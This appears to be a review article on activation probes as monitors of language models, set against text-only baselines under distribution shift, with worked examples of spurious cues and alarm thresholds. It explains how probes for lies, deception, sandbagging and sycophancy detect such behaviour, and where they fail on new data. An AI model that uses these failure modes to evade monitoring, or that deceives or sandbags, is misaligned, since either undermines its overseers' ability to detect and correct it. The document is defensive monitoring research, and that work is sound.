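# Activation probes versus black-box baselines under distribution shift

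## Probes, text-based baselines and distribution shift

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input, rather than the model's words, and predicts, for example, whether a statement is true, a reply is a lie, or a request is dangerous. Researchers have trained probes on many labelled datasets, and Google has deployed some. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that check whether users are asking Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. A deployed probe soon has to classify text unlike its training examples. Does it still work on such text, and does it work better than methods that use the text alone?

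Consider a lie detector. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, started from 5,202 short statements, each with the label true or false. "Paris is in Italy" is one of the false ones. They ran the statements through two open language models of about eight billion parameters each and trained a probe to separate true from false. Then they applied the probe to conversations in which an assistant tells a truth or a falsehood built from the same statements. In the short conversations the telling sentence comes at the very end. In the longer ones the talk carries on after it, so that the falsehood sits further back. The facts, the models and the meaning of the labels all stayed as they were, and only the surroundings of the sentence were new. (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens wrote the assistant's replies in advance, so "lie"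 here just means a falsehood, with no intention behind it.)

### Activations and probes

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to every vector. One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from other tokens. Another part, a small neural network called an MLP, transforms each token's vector by itself. Leaving out some rescaling, the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives the rule as:

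new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

An activation is the vector at one layer and one token. In the models that Ichmoukhamedov and Martens used, it has 4,096 entries, and a thousand-token conversation produces a thousand such vectors at every layer. Because attention moves information between tokens, the activation at the last token of "Paris is in Italy" can reflect the whole sentence. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens trained their probes on the last token's activation. In their longer conversations, though, the last token belongs to the small talk, so the probe can succeed only if information about the earlier falsehood has reached that token.

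A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of a frozen model. Frozen means that training adjusts the probe and leaves the model alone. Most of the probes in this literature are linear. A linear probe computes

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *h* is the activation, *w* is a learned list of numbers of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The dot product *w* · *h* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it. Training chooses *w* and *b* so that examples with the label "lie" score high and the others low. Whoever runs the probe then picks a threshold, and a score above it counts as an alarm.

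Each token has its own activation, but a whole conversation gets one label, so a probe also needs a rule for combining tokens. Some probes use only the last token, some average over all tokens, and some take the highest score anywhere in the text. The choice matters for long inputs because averaging over a million tokens can hide a single harmful sentence, while taking the maximum over that many tokens makes a stray high score more likely.

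*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear classifier probe as a tool for studying what the successive layers of a neural network do. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, traces the idea to 2015 work on predicting grammatical properties from word vectors. Grammar remained the main subject for some years. Linguists use probes to learn about the model, such as whether a layer encodes part of speech, whereas somebody will act on the output of a probe used as a lie detector. A practical advantage of such a probe is that it adds only its own arithmetic, since the monitored model computes its activations anyway.

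Some probes use the output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of the raw activation. An SAE is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite activations in a more legible form. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total size of the numbers, which pushes the network to represent each activation with only a few active units, called latents, out of many thousands. A language model can write a short description of a latent after reading the passages on which the latent fires most strongly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs with about 16,000 to one million latents, including one described as "mentions of living rooms". An SAE probe is a classifier that takes latents as its inputs. If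 one latent fired only on falsehoods, a probe could rely on that latent alone.

### Methods that use only text

A black-box baseline does the same task from the studied model's inputs and outputs, without its activations. The most common is a judge, a language model instructed to classify the text. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, get a graded score from a judge by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes. They also fine-tune text classifiers by replacing the last layer of a language model with a classification layer and retraining the whole network on labelled text. Such a classifier has its own activations but never receives those of the studied model. A third method is to ask the studied model whether its answer was true, which is called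 self-report. A classifier that only counts words takes little compute, and its score serves as a floor, because if a probe does no better, there is no evidence that it detects more than vocabulary.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a classifier is trained on and the data it is used on. In the notation of *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), the source and target distributions are equal in the ordinary case and differ under shift. If a researcher tests a probe on a random fifth of a dataset held out from training, the test is in-distribution, because the examples are new but come from the same source. A test on data from another source is out-of-distribution, and a probe's score on it without retraining is called its transfer.

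The mildest kind of distribution shift is a new topic or wording. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens test on statements about cities after removing all such statements from the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues altered the spelling of names in some test sets and replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. They also changed the language of three other test sets, which is a harsher shift because the new text may share almost no words with the training text. These alterations are not intended to change the correct answers.

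A new task is a more demanding test of a probe. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, train probes on role-playing scenarios in which a model deceives someone, then test them on scenarios about insider trading and on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. The label is "deceptive" throughout, but the behaviour it describes changes. Whether one probe should cover all these behaviours depends partly on what counts as deception.

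Prompt length can change while the task stays the same. The short attack prompts of Kramár and colleagues have fewer than 10,000 tokens, whereas their long benign test prompts average more than 900,000, mostly program code surrounding an ordinary request. The data can also shift from synthetic to real. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to write their training examples, and tested on material that included medical records and conversations with real users. Developers often have to train on synthetic data because real examples of the behaviour they worry about may be scarce or private.

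In all of these cases the model is fixed and the text changes, but the model can also change while the text stays the same. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) deals with probes left in place after developers fine-tune a model or quantize it (store its weights at lower numerical precision), so that the same sentence produces different activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) moves a probe to a different model, in some experiments with new data at the same time. This kind of shift affects the compared methods unequally, because a separate judge that receives the same text gives the same verdict whatever has happened inside the monitored model.

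A distribution shift may even make the correct label depend on how lying is defined. Suppose a user tells a model to play a flat-earther, and the model says that the Earth is flat. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count this as a lie, because they measure lies against what the model consistently asserts in its default role as a helpful assistant. Someone who measured lies against the character's beliefs would not count it as a lie, and would therefore mark a probe's output as right where von Klinski and colleagues mark it as wrong.

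### Ranking scores and counting alarms

The usual summary of a detector's quality is the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simpler reading as a probability. Draw one positive example (a lie, say) and one negative example (an honest reply) at random; the AUROC is the chance that the lie gets the higher score. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

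AUROC = Pr(*S*⁺ > *S*⁻) + ½ Pr(*S*⁺ = *S*⁻)

where *S*⁺ and *S*⁻ are the two scores and a tie counts as half. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest replies score 0.6 and 0.1, then three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the detector has things backwards more often than not.

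The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. This makes it convenient for comparing methods whose scores run on different scales, but it can hide problems under distribution shift. If every score in the new data rises by the same amount, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but the old threshold is now too low and triggers too many alarms. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens deliberately leave this problem out of their experiment. They re-centre the activations for each topic and format, so the experiment tests whether the direction *w* carries over but not whether the constant *b* does.

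For a detector that has to raise alarms, one also needs the false-positive rate, the share of negatives wrongly flagged at a given threshold. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of positives that the detector catches. Many papers fix the false-positive rate and report recall, for example recall at a 1% false-positive rate. This recall can be very low even when the AUROC is high. Suppose that, of 1,000 harmless conversations, 20 score above every harmful one and 980 score below every harmful one. The AUROC is 0.98. But a threshold that flags at most 1% of the harmless conversations can flag only ten of them, so it must be above the score of every harmful conversation, and recall is zero.

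The false-positive rate is set as low as 1% because the events of interest are rare. If 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are bad, a detector that catches 90% of them at a 1% false-positive rate raises 90 true alarms. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless conversations, or about 10,000, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. Catching all 100 bad conversations would hardly help, because the 10,000 false alarms would remain. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms alongside the 90 true ones, few enough for a person to review. On a balanced test set of 100 bad and 100 harmless conversations, the original detector would raise 90 true alarms and only one false alarm.

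This argument is old in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day, with two break-ins that leave traces in ten records each. Even a detector that caught all 20 records would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

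The false-positive rate also depends on whether one counts messages or conversations. Gao points out that a 5% rate per message becomes about 40% per conversation if a harmless conversation offers ten independent chances for a false alarm. The consequences of a false alarm depend on what it triggers. Sending a conversation to a slower, more careful check wastes some computing, but blocking a paying customer does more harm. With such consequences in mind, Kramár and colleagues choose their thresholds by a formula that gives false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks.

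### The hope and the doubt

The hope behind using probes on new data is that they detect something that stays the same when the wording or context changes. Suppose that a model computes some internal quantity that is high for true statements and low for false ones. The quantity would be low for "Paris is in Italy" whether the sentence appeared in French, in a chat or in the middle of a long report. A probe that had found this quantity would keep working where a classifier that had learned from the words would fail. This hope rests on what Barez and colleagues call the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation's position along this direction measures how strongly the concept is present. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts, while the weak version covers only some. Barez and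 colleagues accept the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings but reject it as a universal law.

A probe is also fitted to labelled examples, and any direction that separates them will do, whether or not it represents truth. If every lie in the training set follows an instruction to lie, and every honest reply follows an instruction to be honest, a probe can score perfectly by detecting the instruction. A feature like this, which correlates with the label in the training data but not in general, is called a spurious cue. Von Klinski and colleagues name subtler candidates. Developers train models to be honest, so a true answer is usually also the more probable answer and the one that complies with the model's instructions. A probe for "truth" might therefore be tracking probability or compliance. The mistake would go unnoticed until somebody tested the probe on data where the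 cue no longer matched the truth.

A model's activations may contain a stable direction for truth even when a probe learns a different direction that happened to fit its training examples. Yoo and Skapars test for this by training a second probe on labelled data from the new task. If the second probe works and the first does not, the information was there and the first probe had learned the wrong direction. A fine-tuned text classifier can also learn cues that only happen to fit its training examples, since it learns from the same kind of labelled data. A judge that works from a written instruction has no such training set to pick up cues from, though it may make other mistakes.

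## How a linear probe is trained and why it can fail on new data

To train a probe, a researcher runs the frozen model on labelled texts and saves the activations. The researcher then chooses a layer, combines the activations across tokens, fits a direction and sets a threshold. The labelled data guide all of these steps, so any of them can fit the probe to quirks of that data.

### From a text to a score

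Most researchers train a probe on a single layer. Kramár and colleagues use one from the middle of the model. McKenzie and colleagues chose theirs by cross-validation, splitting their synthetic training data into five parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other four. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, accuracy rose until layer 30 and then declined slowly. They used layer 31, based on an earlier run. A probe can also combine layers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which covers probes for questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, reports that performance worsens as the number of layers shrinks.

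Choosing the best of 80 layers by score and then reporting that same score would overstate the probe's performance, since some layers do well by luck. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, avoid this with nested cross-validation. The inner loop chooses the layer, and the outer loop scores the probe on examples not used to choose it.

Combining the tokens is usually called pooling. With a linear probe, averaging the scores gives the same result as averaging the activations. Besides the last-token, mean and maximum rules, researchers use weighted averages. Softmax pooling gives each token a weight proportional to exp(score/φ), so the result approaches the mean when φ is large and the maximum when φ is small. An attention probe learns a second direction just for the weights, so a token can have a large weight without having a high score.

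When McKenzie and colleagues applied their probes to new datasets, the attention, softmax and mean rules did best, and the last-token rule did consistently poorly. Their explanation is that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation. But on one set of medical dialogues, the rules based on a maximum did nearly as well as the best ones, perhaps because a few words were enough to show whether a dialogue was high-stakes. Choosing a pooling rule means guessing where in a text the evidence lies, and the evidence may lie elsewhere in new data.

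Once the probe has a direction, it needs a threshold. Kramár and colleagues set the threshold using separate validation examples and draw their test sets from other distributions, so that the test data doesn't influence it.

### Three ways to fit the direction

Write *y* = +1 for a positive example and *y* = −1 for a negative one. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty chooses *w* and *b* to minimise

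average of log(1 + exp(−*y*(*w* · *h* + *b*))) + (λ/2)‖*w*‖²

The first term is large for an example on the wrong side of the boundary and close to zero for one far out on the correct side, so the examples near the boundary have the most influence. The second term, the penalty, keeps the weights small by adding λ/2 times the sum of their squares. It matters because activations are long. Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 entries, and in that many dimensions a flat boundary can separate any 8,000 points in general position, whatever their labels. When the boundary can separate all the training examples, the weights would grow for as long as training continued if there were no penalty. Mehri and Schütze set λ to 0.01 and also compress each activation to 16 numbers before fitting.

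A simpler method skips the optimisation and takes the difference of the class means:

*w* = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average activation of the positive examples and μ₋ that of the negative ones. The third method corrects this difference by the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each entry varies within a class and how the entries vary together:

*w* = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) credit Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark with the use of both formulas in probing, and note that the corrected version is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method.

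The methods differ in how they weigh correlated features. The difference of means treats every entry separately, so if ten entries carry the same information, that information counts ten times. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ removes the double counting. It can also give weight to an entry whose average is the same in both classes, if subtracting that entry cancels noise in another. Logistic regression also accounts for this overlap, because it fits all the weights together. Its penalty makes it spread weight over near-copies of a feature rather than rely on one.

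### An example with two coordinates

Suppose activations had only two entries. The first is a true signal of lying, which averages +1 in lies and −1 in honest replies. The second is a spurious cue, such as a trace of the instruction to lie, which averages +2 in lies and −2 in honest replies. Each entry also has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1.

The difference of the class means is (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4), which has the same direction as (1, 2). The noise is equal and uncorrelated, so Σ is the identity matrix and the correction changes nothing. Logistic regression also finds this direction, because with equally many lies and honest replies the log-odds of a lie are exactly 2*h*₁ + 4*h*₂. The penalty shortens the weight vector without changing its direction. All three methods therefore give the cue twice the weight of the signal, which is the correct weighting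 for the training data.

The score is *h*₁ + 2*h*₂. Its average is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 for lies and −5 for honest replies, and its variance within each class is 1² + 2² = 5. The AUROC is the probability that a random lie scores higher than a random honest reply. The difference between the two scores has mean 10 and variance 5 + 5 = 10, so it is positive with probability Φ(10/√10) = Φ(3.16) = 0.999, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a probe on the signal alone, with direction (1, 0), the difference has mean 2 and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so the AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92.

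Now let the cue change while the signal stays as it was:

| Average of the cue (lies / honest replies) | Gap in average score, probe (1, 2) | AUROC, probe (1, 2) | AUROC, probe (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 / −2, as in training | 5 − (−5) = 10 | Φ(10/√10) = 0.999 | 0.92 |
| 0 / 0, uninformative | 1 − (−1) = 2 | Φ(2/√10) = 0.74 | 0.92 |
| −2 / +2, reversed | −3 − 3 = −6 | Φ(−6/√10) = 0.03 | 0.92 |

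When the cue is uninformative, the probe still doubles the cue's noise, so it does worse than the signal alone. When the cue reverses, the probe puts 97% of pairs in the wrong order. Inverted scores also occur in practice, for instance when some truth probes are applied to negated statements. On the training distribution, an alarm threshold of 0.2 flags 1% of honest replies and catches 98% of lies. With an uninformative cue, the same threshold flags 30% of honest replies and catches 64% of lies.

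Testing on held-out data from the same source cannot reveal any of this. The held-out lies also have an average cue of +2, so the expected AUROC is 0.999 however many there are. The wrong probe would score higher on this test, at 0.999 against 0.92. Choosing a layer, penalty or pooling rule by cross-validation has the same problem, since the chosen layer may be the one where the cue is clearest. No statistic from the training distribution can show which of the two entries is the true signal, because both predict the label there.

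Training on data in which the cue is uncorrelated with the label helps. If half the training examples had the cue reversed, its average would be zero in both classes and all three methods would return (1, 0). The training AUROC would drop to 0.92, but the probe would work better on new data. However, someone has to suspect the cue before they can build such a dataset. McKenzie and colleagues removed synthetic examples that a word-counting classifier could sort by giveaway words such as "minor" or "trivial". This addresses cues in the vocabulary but leaves subtler ones in place.

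The fitting method matters when features are correlated. If an exact copy of the cue is added as a third entry, the difference of means becomes (1, 2, 2), and the two cue entries together have four times the weight of the signal. The training AUROC is still 0.999, but when the cue is uninformative, the AUROC drops to 0.63, compared with 0.74 without the copy. Correcting for covariance gives the direction (1, 1, 1), and the probe behaves as it did before the copy was added. This correction requires a generalised inverse because an exact copy makes Σ singular.

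The correction can also make a probe worse on new data, so neither formula is safer in general. Suppose the cue is replaced by an entry that has the same average in both classes but whose noise has a correlation of 0.8 with the noise in the signal. The difference of means gives this entry zero weight and has an AUROC of 0.92. The corrected direction is (1, −0.8), which subtracts the shared noise and raises the AUROC to 0.99. If the noise is no longer shared in the new data, the subtraction only adds noise, and the corrected direction's AUROC drops to 0.87.

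Real experiments also show gains on familiar data that shrink or vanish elsewhere. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam probes on ten or fewer spam emails and compared balanced training sets with sets that had 1,750 harmless emails. For their five best probes, the extra harmless emails raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 0.093 on other emails from the same collection, but lowered it by 0.031 on text messages. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes estimate language learners' proficiency from their writing. The probes' agreement with the true grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.587 in-distribution and 0.379 on other collections, and their lead over the baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. According to the paper, this happened because the probes had picked up cues such as language and topic.

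### Spurious features when the concept is easy to detect

In the two-coordinate example, the probe uses the cue because it improves training accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use such cues even when the model represents the concept well enough to separate the classes without them. They assume that the concept and the other features occupy separate entries of the activation, and that the concept's entries alone classify every training example correctly. Their probe is a max-margin classifier, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. The result is relevant to logistic regression because, on separable data and without a penalty, the direction it learns converges to the max-margin direction if training continues indefinitely.

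The proof starts from a clean probe, one that uses only the concept. Its margin depends on the few examples closest to the boundary. Suppose a spurious feature agrees with the label on those examples. Giving the feature a little weight moves them further from the boundary, and the other examples are far enough away to stay outside the margin even where the feature disagrees with the label. The margin grows, so the clean probe was not the max-margin probe.

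For example, suppose the hardest examples have a concept value of ±1 and a spurious value of ±0.5, both with the sign of the label. A probe with direction (1, 0) uses only the concept and has a margin of 1. A probe with direction (1, 0.5) also uses the spurious feature and has a margin of (1 + 0.25)/√1.25 = 1.118. An easier positive example, with concept value 3 and spurious value −0.5, is still 2.46 from the second probe's boundary. Both probes classify all these examples correctly, but training favors the second because its margin is larger.

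The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that the spurious feature gets a nonzero weight, and a small weight may be harmless. If the spurious value of a hard positive example flips from 0.5 to −0.5, the probe's score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the answer is still right. The value would have to fall below −2 to cause an error. A penalty on the weights or early stopping also keeps logistic regression from reaching the max-margin solution.

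To get evidence from real text, Kumar, Tan and Sharma tested methods that use a probe to delete a concept. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, then tried to delete the presence of negation words such as "never", which often go with contradiction. They started with a classifier that did not use negation, then repeatedly trained a probe for negation and deleted the probe's direction from the activations. If the probes had found only negation, the contradiction classifier would have kept its accuracy. Instead, its accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation between negation and contradiction except zero. The drop alone is weak evidence, because enough deletions would ruin any representation, but the exception at zero correlation points to the correlation as the cause.

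They also propose a spuriousness score that applies to probes in general. The score is |1 − *A*/*A**|, where *A* is the probe's accuracy on examples in which cue and label disagree, and *A** is a clean probe's accuracy on the same examples. In the two-coordinate example, with a threshold of zero, the probe (1, 2) gets 9% of these examples right and a probe that uses only the signal gets 84%, for a score of 0.89. The score requires labels for the cue, so it too can be used only for cues that someone has already thought of.

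### Frozen features against fine-tuning

An older result from image recognition gives reason for optimism about linear probes. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning a whole pretrained image model with training a linear probe, in this case an L2-penalised logistic regression on frozen activations from the layer before the output. Fine-tuning had a slightly higher average accuracy in-distribution (85.1% against 82.9%), but the probe did better on ten out-of-distribution test sets (66.2% against 59.3%).

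The probe did better on eight of the ten datasets. Its two losses were on datasets built to replicate the original as closely as possible. Much of its average lead came from three datasets, where it was ahead by 18 to 24 points; across the other seven it led by about one point. In the largest of the three, the models trained on sketches and were tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. The probe was already ahead in-distribution on that dataset.

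Their explanation is that fine-tuning distorts features. Fine-tuning usually starts with a random output layer, and the layers below it change while it is learning. In the simplified linear network they analyse, these changes affect only the directions that the training examples span. Features of the training data shift while features in other directions stay the same, and the output layer is fitted to the shifted features. Training a probe does not change any features. They therefore trained a probe first and started fine-tuning from it, which gave 85.7% accuracy in-distribution and 68.9% out-of-distribution, better than either method alone.

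None of this protects a probe from spurious cues. The theory assumes good pretrained features and a label that depends on them in the same way everywhere, so it excludes the case of the reversed cue. The probes also lost accuracy in practice. On an animal-naming task where the training and test images showed different kinds of bear, the probe's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 82.2%, a smaller drop than the fine-tuned network's, from 97.1% to 77.8%.

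Later work on language models partly supports this pattern. The closest match is *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* by Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023). They trained LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta, to pick which of two responses better follows an instruction, and tested it on other kinds of instruction. In-distribution, a difference-of-means direction reached 86% accuracy, compared with 94% for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small additions to the weights. Out-of-distribution, they measured each method's accuracy gain over choosing the response the model finds more probable, then divided that gain by the accuracy that training on the target data could reach. The direction gained 12% and LoRA 4%, out of a possible gain of about 48%.

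That resembles the result from images, but the comparison is biased against standard fine-tuning because the 15 shifts in this benchmark were chosen partly because fine-tuning did badly on them. On the shifts that Clymer and colleagues call extreme, such as from programming to US history, the two methods tied at 7%. On those designed to expose a particular wrong rule, the direction led 14% to 9%. It also performed close to chance, or worse, on 6 of the 15 benchmark shifts.

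The remedy, training a probe first and then fine-tuning, has better support than the original comparison. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, found that with RoBERTa, too, this beats plain fine-tuning both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, and changes the features less. Their result supports the distortion theory, but not using a probe by itself.

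A probe's performance also depends on whether the model has good features for the concept. Mehri and Schütze fine-tuned eleven language models on invented facts that followed a hidden rule, for example that every European place has a crab as its emblem, and then tested them on cases left out of the training. The more accurately a linear probe could recover the underlying relation (here, the continent) before fine-tuning, the better the models did on these cases afterwards, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 across 70 relations. The new cases came from the same relations as the old ones, so this did not test distribution shift, but it suggests that the quality of frozen features varies a great deal from one relation to another.

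Comparisons between probes and text classifiers usually vary more than whether the features are frozen. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on activations from a 70-billion-parameter model, but the models they fine-tuned had between 1 and 12 billion parameters. On out-of-distribution data, the probes beat the fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and lost to the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Neither result isolates the effect of freezing the features, because the model's size and family changed along with the method.

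## What a probe should be compared with

A probe in *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) sorts descriptions into ten emotions with 63.6% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. But a classifier that only counts words gets 54.6%, and a probe on the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the model's first layer, gets 54.5%. The model's layers therefore add about nine points to what a classifier can get from vocabulary alone. The paper also reports a probe trained on randomly shuffled labels, which scored 10.6%. This shows that the training procedure does not produce high scores from meaningless labels, but it does not measure how accurate a classifier could be using only vocabulary.

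### Word counts and fine-tuned classifiers

A word-count classifier takes very little compute to train or run. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a typical one. It represents each prompt as a list of numbers, one per word in the vocabulary, recording how often the word occurs, with less weight for words that appear in most prompts (TF-IDF). Logistic regression then learns one weight per word. The paper also tries pairs of adjacent words, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length alone, and uses the best of these classifiers as its baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) likewise measures how far its probes outperform the strongest of several simple baselines, including one that always guesses the more common label.

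A probe that beats a word-count classifier is responding to more than surface wording, but anyone who reads the text may still be able to see what else it responds to. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier has an AUROC of 0.83 on sentiment and a probe has 0.97, because word counts miss sarcasm and phrases like "not bad", which a human reader would catch.

In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes for sycophantic replies beat word counts by 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC on one model and by 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama-3.1-8B. The paper concludes from the larger gap that Llama's activations contain "some information beyond what is present in the text", but the gap only shows that they contain information beyond the word counts.

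Some published probes do not beat even this baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, examined probes that infer a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The probes' published accuracies are 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier using short sequences of words and characters reached 0.92 to 0.98 on the same conversations. Language models had written those conversations while role-playing users with the given attribute. The probes' accuracies therefore don't establish that Llama represents its user's age, though it may.

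A fine-tuned text classifier can use word order and context, and it learns from the same labels as the probe. It takes more compute, because it requires training a second network and running it on every text. It is also the closest match for a probe under distribution shift, because both are trained on one distribution and tested on another. If the probe does better, the reason may be the studied model's activations, the use of frozen features, or just the size of the model that produced them. Model size also differed in the comparison by McKenzie and colleagues.

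Leaving out a fine-tuned classifier can make a probe look better than it is. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) compared probes on ChatGPT-4o with prompting the same model, but not with a fine-tuned classifier. They report anecdotally that a much smaller fine-tuned model matched or slightly beat their best methods at detecting harassment and violence, though that model was trained on a different, larger dataset.

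### Self-report and the logit margin

Self-report requires asking the studied model one extra question at the end of a conversation. The model can use its earlier activations when it answers, but the observer sees only the answer. If a probe beats self-report, it read something from the activations that the model's answer did not reveal. The model might be unable to report it, or training might have taught it not to.

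Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested self-report on a kind of sycophancy. Four models read anecdotes from an online forum and judged whether the poster was in the wrong, after the user had hinted at an answer. Oldfield and colleagues kept the cases in which the model gave the hinted answer. The task was to tell whether it would have answered differently without the hint. Asking the models gave AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.80. Monitors trained on the models' internal states reached 0.96 to 0.98. (These monitors were small additions to the model's weights, so they could learn more than a linear probe can.)

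That looks like a large advantage for reading internal states. However, a much simpler number recovers most of it. The logit margin is the gap between the log-probabilities of two candidate answers, here

margin = log *p*(other answer) − log *p*(hinted answer)

A model that barely preferred the hinted answer is more likely to have needed the hint. This margin of preference requires no training and scored 0.92 to 0.96, so the trained monitors' lead shrank to between 0.01 and 0.05.

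The margin is not strictly a black-box baseline, because it does not appear in the text of the answer. A language model computes a token's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, as the dot product of the last layer's activation *h* with a vector *u* for that token. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same constant from each, which cancels when we take the difference between two tokens. Ignoring some rescaling, the margin is therefore (*u*₁ − *u*₂) · *h*, a linear probe on the last layer whose direction comes from the model's output weights rather than from labelled examples. A trained probe that beats it shows that the activations contain information about the behaviour beyond the model's confidence in its answer.

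Oldfield and colleagues picked out the examples whose label changed when they paraphrased the prompt. On these, the margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the others, and the trained monitors often outperformed it by more. The margin also needs a short list of candidate answers, which a long agent task may not have.

### Judges, weak and strong

A judge model reads the whole text again. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every conversation with a model as capable as the monitored one could double the cost of running the service. They report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a judge.

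If a probe beats a judge of the same size, it has used information that the prompt did not elicit. Tillman and Mossing come close to isolating this effect. They show ChatGPT-4o a passage, ask whether it contains, say, violence, and score the passage by the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No". They also train a probe on the activation at the last token of the same prompt. The judge and the probe therefore use the same run of the model and differ only in how the result is read out. With enough training data the probe did better, most clearly at telling whether the model's answers to obscure factual questions were correct. But the probe also learned from labels, so its lead can't be attributed entirely to information that the prompt failed to elicit.

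A judge might do better with a different prompt, but Kramár and colleagues tried eight alternatives to theirs and found no significant improvement, which makes a badly worded prompt a less likely explanation for their results. They also varied the strength of the judge. The monitored model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judges were Flash itself, the weaker Flash Lite and the stronger Pro. Their best probes beat Flash Lite and performed about as well as Flash and Pro. If Flash Lite had been the only judge, the experiment would have seemed to favour activations over text. The full set of results supports the more modest claim that a probe can substitute for a good judge while using less compute.

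A probe's accuracy suggests that the activations hold information missing from the text only if the probe beats the best available text reader. Even then, the text reader may just lack knowledge of this particular model, because a model computes its activations from the text and its own weights. When the label is whether a statement about geography is true, a judge with more knowledge of geography can match the probe. General knowledge may not be enough to predict whether this model would have changed its answer without a hint, so one would have to replay the text through the model to see how much of the information another run recovers.

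### Trained probes and untrained judges

A probe can do worse on a new dataset because the examples are harder for any method or because the direction it learned no longer fits. A judge that works from a written instruction has no labelled training set, so if it scores lower on the new dataset, either that dataset is harder for it or the labels there match the instruction less well. It makes little sense to say that the judge "generalises poorly" from the original dataset, since it learned nothing from it.

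This makes an untrained judge useful as a rough gauge of difficulty. Suppose a probe's AUROC falls from 0.95 on familiar data to 0.85 on a new dataset. If a judge falls from 0.90 to 0.80 on the same two datasets, the new data's greater difficulty could explain the probe's entire drop. If the judge stays at 0.90, the shift itself is more likely the cause. The gauge is rough because an example that is hard for a judge can be easy for a probe. If the new data has labels, a second probe trained on it, like the one Yoo and Skapars use, is a better gauge.

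Differences in difficulty between test sets can also hide how much a shift hurts a probe's performance. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and also trained on one conversation format and tested on another. The probes sometimes scored higher out of distribution than in distribution, which Tillman and Mossing attributed to test sets of unequal difficulty.

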